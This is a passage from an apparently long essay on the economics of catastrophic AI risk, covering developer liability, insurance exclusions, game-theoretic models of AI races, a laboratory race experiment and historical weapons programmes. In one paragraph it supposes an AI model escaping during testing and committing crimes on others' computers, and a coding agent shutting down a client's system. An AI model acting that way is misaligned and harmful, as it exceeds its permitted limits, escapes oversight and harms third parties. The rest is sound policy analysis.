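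Trout judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Small companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These judgements rest on accounts from 2025, and the latter two companies have since become much richer. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the largest developers can now afford many liabilities, though one major incident could still exhaust their reserves. Specialist insurers, which have a commercial interest in selling cover, put the potential claims in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

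Trout had expected bankruptcy to be the main problem with liability and was surprised to conclude otherwise. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Founders may be too optimistic to expect an accident. A developer also pays for safety research up front while its rivals learn from the results, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of them all. Competition for market share further discourages spending on safety. If Trout is right, making developers richer or fining them more will help less than the simple theory of liability suggests.

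### Accidents that customers notice

Trout separates accidents that hurt a developer's customers from those that hurt strangers. A coding agent that shuts down a client's main computer system will cost its maker sales. But if a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, its developer may not lose any customers. Markets therefore do more to prevent the first kind of accident, and liability matters more for the second.

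*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses the first kind with a model of one AI provider and several competing firms that use its system. The firms might be travel agencies with a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider decides how much safety training to do, and then each agency negotiates a fee with it. The agencies can pay for further training before they compete for customers. When accidents happen, only the agencies lose reputation or pay fines.

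Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and help it win business from the others. The provider may spend too little. Its training benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. The agencies might gladly pay more between them for a safer system, yet each one negotiates separately. (Tsoy finds much the same when the provider is liable too.)

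In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment in safety. But a very strict minimum cuts profits, so agencies may give up the chatbot, or the provider may leave the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer and colleagues, models one provider and one firm, and finds that a weak minimum can make the final product less safe than no minimum at all. The provider knows that the law will make the firm reach the minimum, so it may do less itself.

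A minimum can backfire in this way only when it is lower than the level of safety the companies would have chosen anyway. If they would have reached six on a scale of ten, a minimum of four might backfire, but a minimum of six could not. Tsoy says the models differ partly because Laufer and colleagues do not directly include competition or bargaining over fees. It isn't obvious which model is closer to the real industry, so a regulator who sets a minimum ought to have some idea of what companies already do.

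Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. The travel agencies invest in safety because accidents are common enough to raise their costs, whereas a disaster that had never happened would not have raised them. The model therefore gives us good reason to expect better chatbots, but little reason to think that nobody will build a dangerous agent.

### What compulsory insurance could add

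Insurance could make a developer pay for the risk of a rare disaster every year through its premium, and pay less if it reduced the risk. But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the accident. It reduces harm only if the insurer more than makes up for this, for instance by inspecting the developer, charging more for dangerous practices or refusing cover. The insurer would also need to tell a safe developer from a reckless one, which is hard when the technology is new and there have been few disasters.

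A developer has little reason to insure against losses that bankruptcy would spare it anyway. Trout therefore proposes requiring a few major developers to buy insurance, but only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover, since a developer that set up its own private insurer would be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject but did not fund the research.

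Even so, the premium might change little. In the example of a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the developer bore only 4 per cent of the expected harm. If it had to buy $20 billion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be $200 million, which would double its share to 8 per cent. Because it expected to make $1 billion after costs, it would still build the system.

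An insurer's power to refuse cover may matter more than the premium it charges. If the law required insurance before training or deployment, a refusal would stop the project however profitable it was. An insurer that could lose at most $20 billion would have good reason to examine the project closely, but less reason to care whether the damage was $50 billion or $500 billion, because its own loss would be the same.

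Insurance cannot cover some dangers. It covers accidents, so a terrorist who uses an AI system to attack a city cannot insure against the damage. Nobody could collect on a policy after human extinction, and Trout accepts that such risks are commercially uninsurable. The hope is that measures against smaller disasters would also make the largest ones less likely.

### What insurers have done so far

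Insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. By late 2025, broad AI exclusions were appearing in many kinds of business policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* (2025). AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use that permission. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

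State commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from cover, according to press reports cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, an American think tank. CSIS argues that insurers are now regulating AI by withdrawing cover, because many businesses cannot in practice do what they cannot insure.

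That may be too strong. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the new exclusions. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies. The law firm, which advises policyholders, expects this to change as policies come up for renewal.

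The exclusions also apply regardless of how dangerous an AI system is. The definition in Verisk's clauses, given in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code. That includes both a chatbot that writes advertisements and an agent that can break into networks. Such a clause may discourage a hospital from using AI, but it gives the developer no reason to make one agent safer than another.

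Insurers that do sell AI cover have a better chance of encouraging safety. Armilla, a specialist firm, tests a model for weaknesses and reviews the customer's controls before offering a policy, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It refuses to insure anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health. These policies mainly concern mistakes that harm a business or its clients, which markets already give companies some reason to avoid.

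The amounts are also small. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.25 per cent of Trout's $20 billion. The head of another AI insurer told the newspaper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But they cannot price the risk that a fault in a widely used model produces thousands of claims at once.

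## How competition changes what gets built

Liability and insurance deter a developer only if it can avoid losses by not building. If a rival will build the same kind of system anyway, the developer may suffer a catastrophe whatever it does.

### Why a firm might join a race it dislikes

In this example with illustrative numbers, two firms can each build a dangerous system. If one or both do, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If there is no catastrophe, a lone builder wins a prize of 100, while two builders each have an even chance of winning it. If there is a catastrophe, each firm loses 300, whether or not it built a system.

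If its rival is not building, a firm expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100 from building and 0 from abstaining, so it abstains. If its rival is building, the firm expects 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 300 = −125 from joining and −150 from abstaining, so it joins.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm abstains | 0 | −150 |
| Firm builds | −100 | −125 |

When the rival builds, the firm's expected loss from catastrophe is 150 whether or not it builds too. Its choice therefore depends only on the gain of 25 from the chance of winning the prize, and it would still build if a catastrophe cost it 3 million. In the build condition, L must therefore mean the losses a developer could avoid by abstaining, which are zero here because the rival builds anyway.

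An army or a rich enthusiast who builds for non-commercial reasons would change the firm's choice in the same way as a rival company. A non-commercial project can therefore create a commercial incentive where there was none.

But if each firm expects the other to abstain, both abstain and get 0 rather than −125. Economists call this a coordination game, because each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In this example, a firm should build only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to build.

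In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each firm does better by building, regardless of what the other does. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each firm loses 60 in a catastrophe instead of 300. A lone builder then expects to gain 20, so both firms build, and each ends up with −5. A larger loss can therefore make restraint easier by removing the incentive to build alone, but it does not deter a firm whose rival is already building.

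The loss from a catastrophe also cancels out of the firm's decision only because a second builder adds no danger. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 per cent to more than about 57 per cent, the firm would abstain. If the loss were 3,000, an increase of one percentage point would be enough to deter it.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity towards one another, e, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

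Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls when μ is large, because differences in skill then decide the race and cutting safety gains a team little.

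Information makes this race more dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows its capability is low has a reason to take risks. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team cuts back on safety if the second team is close behind.

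Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when five teams compete than when two do.

In this model, every team takes part and could choose to be completely safe. The model can therefore explain why competitors become careless, but we cannot use it to predict whether they would stay out of a race that was bound to be dangerous.

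### Building at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers that choice. Two players compete to deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each player D. The follower, who did not deploy first, gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

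Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so D does not affect whether a player prefers to lead. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π). But deployment is worth more than nothing only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

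For example, let π = 0.5, I = 10, D = 300 and S = 0. The players race for any prize worth more than 20, although only a prize worth more than 320 would justify the risk. If D rises to 3,000, they still race for any prize worth more than 20, but only one worth more than 3,020 would justify the risk. A worse catastrophe does not slow this race, and it widens the range of prizes for which the players act against their own interests.

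Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive as long as its rival is deterred. The harm a war would do is then a reason only against striking first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect anyone from the mistakes of whoever is ahead.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. Going first then reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If D is 300, that reduction is worth 30, three times the cost of deploying, so the developer would go ahead even without a prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in Elon Musk's reasons for founding xAI. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore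 have the strongest reason to race.

These results depend on the assumption that the follower's rival will deploy, so waiting can never lead to a world in which nobody does. In the worked example, this means looking only at the column where the rival builds. Tan justifies the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race starts and can sustain cooperation if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan's assumption may suit the last weeks of a close race, but it is less convincing for the years before that, when each developer can see some of what the other is doing and respond.

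### Speed, safety and the size of the market

Firms also have to decide how to divide their money and compute between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving it has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that, as in the worked example, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

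The effect of giving firms more resources also depends on the critical size. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but in a market with few firms they may reduce the chance that it ends in catastrophe, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical size, they increase that chance. A limit on compute could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

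Because rivals in this model respond to one another, it leaves more room for restraint than Tan does. If a firm convinces its competitors that it will move cautiously, they slow down too, and all may end up better off. A public project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect.

Adding competitors does not always make a race more dangerous. In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Polborn's later model leads to a different conclusion because firms divide resources between speed and safety, whereas players in the earlier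 model choose how far to push a single dangerous activity. Whether another AI developer adds to the danger may depend on which model better describes what AI companies do.

### When rivals can slow down together

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop permanently. Development is dangerous, but a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. If another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent, with a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that ends all profits, the firm carries on. Once the monthly risk passes 3 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops as well.

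If the firms can see each other perfectly, they do stop developing their technology. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to carry on alone. Development ends somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the later point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology was about to stop advancing.

Stopping is much harder when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both firms may continue until a disaster happens, as it eventually must. If the delay is fairly short, they stop in the end, but each would prefer to stop second. When a firm thinks its rival is probably the sort that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, stopping immediately becomes possible, although a race to disaster is still possible too.

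Some executives have described their own position in similar terms. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. This is what we would expect to hear from people facing a coordination problem. (It is also a cheap thing to say for someone who expects the condition never to be met.)

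In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, published two months later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the most advanced system is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, only racing can last. When it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, only keeping pace with safety research can last.

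But a risk that is low enough for the firms to accept may be very high for everyone else. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 4 per cent a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 2 per cent. If the firms count only their own lost profits, they are better off racing unless it carries a yearly risk of disaster above 2 per cent. They would accept a risk of 1.5 per cent a year, which comes to a 14 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the losses to society.

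Greater danger restrains firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model but does not affect when they deploy in Tan's. The models differ in how a rival responds when one firm slows down. In Tan's, the rival deploys anyway, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it also fears the disaster and can wait without falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more persuasive where firms can watch each other, but it also requires firms to recognise the danger, since two firms that both put the risk at 1 per cent a year will race even if the true figure is 10 per cent.

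In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides new capabilities until release can build up a lead before its rival responds. The firms choose repeatedly, so each needs to know whether the other has kept to the slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but their model covers a single choice, in which teams that know everyone's capability can see how much they would gain from a gamble. An inspector who confirmed that a firm had paused, without revealing how good its models were, might therefore support restraint without encouraging such gambles.

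### How much slower could laboratories go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the duration and risk of a race between three AI laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

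Gan attributes the difference to two forces. The first is competition for a commercial prize, which rewards a laboratory for finishing before its rivals. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. Gan removes each force in turn.

| Forces at work | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
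|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if we remove it first, but only 39 per cent if we remove the hazard externality first. The average is 65 per cent, falling to 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead. The two forces are hard to separate because they multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger behaves as if each of its gains from speed were three times as large.

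The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on making AI more capable, and sets the strength of the competition so that they choose to spend that much. The model therefore shows how much more slowly laboratories would go under a common rule that served their own interests, if the scenario were right, but it is not evidence that they will race this fast. The common rule is also close to a halt, since at 0.06 per cent nearly all the progress comes from growth in the total supply of compute.

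Under this calculation, laboratories would not choose to spend half their compute this way, however strong the contest, if the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent or the period lasts less than about 13 months. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

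One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Requiring more safety work helps less than it might, because it makes speed less dangerous and so more attractive. When every laboratory has to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, they all race faster and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

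Complete openness would do better, because if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each one's research would speed up all three. They would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, openness would be less effective, because a laboratory that delays publishing gains a head start, and research that stays secret brings back the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to the published findings, and people with non-commercial motives, for whom openness would make building cheaper.

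### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that firms calculate carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race, using the choices of 338 online participants from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the players shared if they tied.

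A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand, also did not predict how they played.

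The rules may partly explain the first of these results. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who chose unsafe development only once could beat a rival who always played safe. That one choice would carry a 10 per cent chance of a setback in the group with the highest maximum risk and just under 7 per cent in the middle group, so it was worth the risk in both.

Among people who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised those odds by about a third.

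The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers looked for an effect of falling behind only after their original predictions had failed. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when they excluded players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

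The experiment also could not show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. Participants who chose unsafe development put only their own points at risk, whereas the models are about a shared catastrophe. The experiment does show that people often take a large risk with their own winnings when it helps them win, and it suggests that they copy each other's risk-taking.

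### Would fewer developers be safer?

In theory, the case for having fewer developers is strongest when there is only one. In the worked example, a lone firm abstains because no rival can make the catastrophe unavoidable. A single owner of all the AI capacity in Pinter's model would also have to consider the whole shared risk to profits, which small owners ignore. Having fewer developers also reduces the chance that one of them misjudges the danger. If each developer had an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking a dangerous system was safe enough to build, the probability that at least one would build it would rise from 10 per cent with one developer to 41 per cent with five.

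Reducing the number of laboratories may achieve much less if more than two remain. In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that, at a given pace, the danger from the industry as a whole does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

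A monopolist can still have reason to build dangerous AI. If the lone firm in the worked example thought a catastrophe would cost it 90 instead of 300, it would expect to gain 5 and go ahead, however much other people stood to lose. Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist likewise continues until the danger outweighs its own profits. A merged firm bears the harm that its former rivals would have suffered, but not the harm to the public. The merger also leaves nobody else with both the skill and the commercial motive to find the firm's mistakes.

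Concentration could be harmful even if the technology worked perfectly. A company that controlled the only advanced AI could charge what it liked and would have great influence over governments. The race models do not count this as a catastrophe, so they make mergers look better than they are. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. A rule that limited how fast every firm could develop AI, without reducing the number of firms, would avoid some of these problems, but it would need a way to catch cheating.

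### One prize and one catastrophe?

Most of these arguments depend on the winner getting much more than everyone else. In the worked example, the firm joined for an expected gain of 25. If it could stay out and still earn 50 whenever its rival succeeded, for instance by selling services that used the rival's AI, it would gain nothing by joining. Halving the strength of the contest in Gan's model cuts the share of compute spent on research from 50 to about 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

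Companies could agree in advance to share a very large prize through a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the model by Armstrong and colleagues and notes that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because coming first is not such a great advantage. But they might have to share a lot, since with the numbers used above for Tan's model, the suicide region disappears only when the follower expects about 48 per cent of the value.

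Today's market looks less like a race for one prize than Tan assumes. Several companies sell agents, and customers can switch when a better one appears. Developers may still believe that the first AGI will end this competition, because it could speed up its owner's research so much that nobody else could catch up. This belief makes them race, whether or not it is true.

The assumption that everyone suffers equally holds best for human extinction. In a smaller disaster, the company responsible may face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals survive. Suppose that in the worked example, the firm that caused the catastrophe lost a further 100. With two builders equally likely to cause it, joining would be worth −150, the same as abstaining. Private penalties can still deter a firm when the shared loss does not, as long as the firm survives to pay them.

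### The United States and China

Governments may value winning much more than companies do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently, and that a treaty would be unstable because either side could easily break out of it. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes this argument and rejects the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that countries should do this, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gains and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

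To illustrate this dispute, suppose the players in the worked example are governments, and losing to a successful rival is worth −400. If the rival is building, joining is worth −225 and abstaining is worth −350, so the pressure to join is much greater than it was for the firms. But a government that is sure its rival will abstain should still abstain, because building alone is worth −100. This makes it a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma, although less suspicion is needed to start a race. Governments would build if they thought a rival more than about 44 per cent likely to do so, compared with 80 per cent for the firms.

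Aschenbrenner's worry about a breakout is therefore more important than the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would have to reassure each government that the other was complying, and reveal any breach early enough for the other side to respond. How early depends on how quickly a country could turn a secret lead into a decisive one. A prisoner's dilemma in which each country chooses once whether to build or abstain leaves out this timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead treats the rivalry as a series of interactions between the two countries.

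Describing AI development as a race between the United States and China also obscures the choices companies make. An American firm may speed up to beat another American firm and then cite China as the reason. If domestic competition is the real cause, a common rule for American firms would slow them down regardless of what China did. But a government that feared China would be less willing to impose such a rule, even if all the firms wanted it.

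## What other technologies show

The history of technology shows what people did when they could build something dangerous or unprofitable, while the models of prices, liability and races show what firms would do if they reasoned as the modellers assume. Economists have also measured how strongly expected profit directs research. Much of this work concerns medicine, where regulators and registries keep good records of new drugs and trials.

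### How strongly profit steers research

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) studied how market size affects drug research by using the ageing of the American baby boomers, which drug companies could not influence. Comparing research with actual sales would have shown little, because research that produces a good drug also raises sales. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for young people's drugs shrank. Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and worked out how much people of each age spent on each one. They then used changes in the age groups' incomes between 1970 and 2000 to calculate each category's potential market size.

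Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 per cent larger potential market was associated with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. In other data, they found that a 1 per cent rise in the potential market was associated with a rise of about 4 per cent in actual sales, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to sales.

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policy changes that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. A 1986 law protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 the government recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared the six diseases with 26 that the policies did not affect, using trials that began between 1983 and 1999.

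In the first years of the data, companies started about one clinical trial every two years for each of the six diseases. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. For the two policies that enlarged the market, each extra dollar of expected annual revenue was associated with about six cents more research spending a year. The increase in trials lasted through the end of the data, so companies were probably not just starting planned trials earlier. But Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents. Higher profits may have moved existing ideas into human trials without producing many new ones.

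The 1986 law is particularly relevant to dangerous technology because it reduced L, the developer's own expected loss, without enlarging the market. Trials of vaccines for whooping cough and for diphtheria and tetanus rose substantially after the law, but trials for polio and for measles, mumps and rubella did not. This is some evidence that fear of lawsuits had been holding back research on some vaccines.

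Firms also avoid research that takes a long time to pay off. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, describe two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A company sponsored a three-year trial in patients with advanced cancer, while an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not spread relied on funding from the US National Cancer Institute. Cancer trials usually have to show that patients live longer, so they take longer when patients have a better prognosis. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials from 1973 to 2011.

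The pattern disappears for blood cancers, where regulators accept blood counts as evidence that a drug works, so researchers don't have to wait for deaths. It is also stronger among privately funded trials than publicly funded ones, although about half the trials in the data have no recorded sponsor. Both findings suggest that the pattern isn't only due to scientists having fewer ideas for treating early cancers.

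Outside medicine, Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included two oil crises. When energy prices rose by 10 per cent, the share of patents that went to energy technologies eventually rose by about 3.5 per cent. The quality of existing knowledge also had a strong effect, so demand was only part of the explanation. Acemoglu and Linn cite research showing that air conditioners sold by the retailer Sears became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy had become expensive, their cost barely changed and they became much more efficient.

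### What the estimates leave out

These studies measure the direction of research, most of it private, but do not test whether an unprofitable technology stays unbuilt for good. Acemoglu and Linn compare each drug category with itself over time, so a kind of drug that nobody ever developed would add nothing to their estimate. All six diseases that Finkelstein studied already had vaccines, and companies were working on better ones.

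The estimates suggest that a moderate fall in profit might change an industry's priorities a lot. If a market 1 per cent smaller means about 4 per cent fewer new drugs, a market 10 per cent smaller means about a third fewer. But with a dangerous technology, whether any are built at all may matter much more than whether nine are built or six.

In Acemoglu and Linn's model, firms do no research on a drug once its market is too small to repay them. But others may still pay for the research. Budish and colleagues found that American regulators had approved only six drugs for preventing cancer, and that all six relied either on publicly funded trials or on a quicker measure of success than whether patients lived longer.

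Researchers pursuing profit can also find something they were not looking for. Acemoglu and Linn mention Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina after people in a clinical study reported side effects. The company ran the study because of the market for heart drugs, and the market for Viagra, which turned out to be very large, played no part in that decision.

### Weapons without customers

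The atomic bomb is a clear example of a technology built without a commercial market. The Manhattan Project cost the American government about $2 billion during the Second World War, more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Companies did much of the work, but profit was hardly their motive. DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, asked only for its costs and a fee of one dollar.

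The government paid because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project. Almost everyone else stayed, since the war with Japan was still going on and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The original reason for the project had gone, but by then it had other purposes, thousands of workers and two enormous factories.

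The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a treaty without inspections may achieve little. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed such weapons. The state paid for everything and hid the budget, so there is no reliable figure for the cost, but estimates of the whole programme's staff run to about 60,000. Its scientists bred plague that resisted antibiotics and prepared smallpox for use in war. The work continued even after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

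Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. But President Nixon had unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. So military rivalry did not push both sides into the same choice, even at the height of the Cold War. The United States suffered no obvious disadvantage from its decision, while the Soviet Union built up a huge programme that it never used in a war.

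Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made chemical weapons with no customers for them and no state backing. It wanted weapons of mass killing because of its prophecies and its hatred of the government, and it paid for them with members' donations and profits from its businesses. By one common estimate, it spent about $30 million on chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

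Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin, which causes botulism, and sprayed the result from vehicles without any visible effect. In 1993 it pumped anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was one used in an animal vaccine and was practically harmless. Even the sarin attack in Tokyo went less well than the cult intended. Its chemists rushed out an impure batch because they expected a police raid, and the attackers released it by poking holes in plastic bags with umbrellas.

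In the terms of the build condition, N was very large and the cult could afford C, but it lacked skill. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members in prison and emphasised how much the work depended on practical knowledge that nobody can get from a book. The leaders also gave important jobs to people they trusted, who were not always able to do them.

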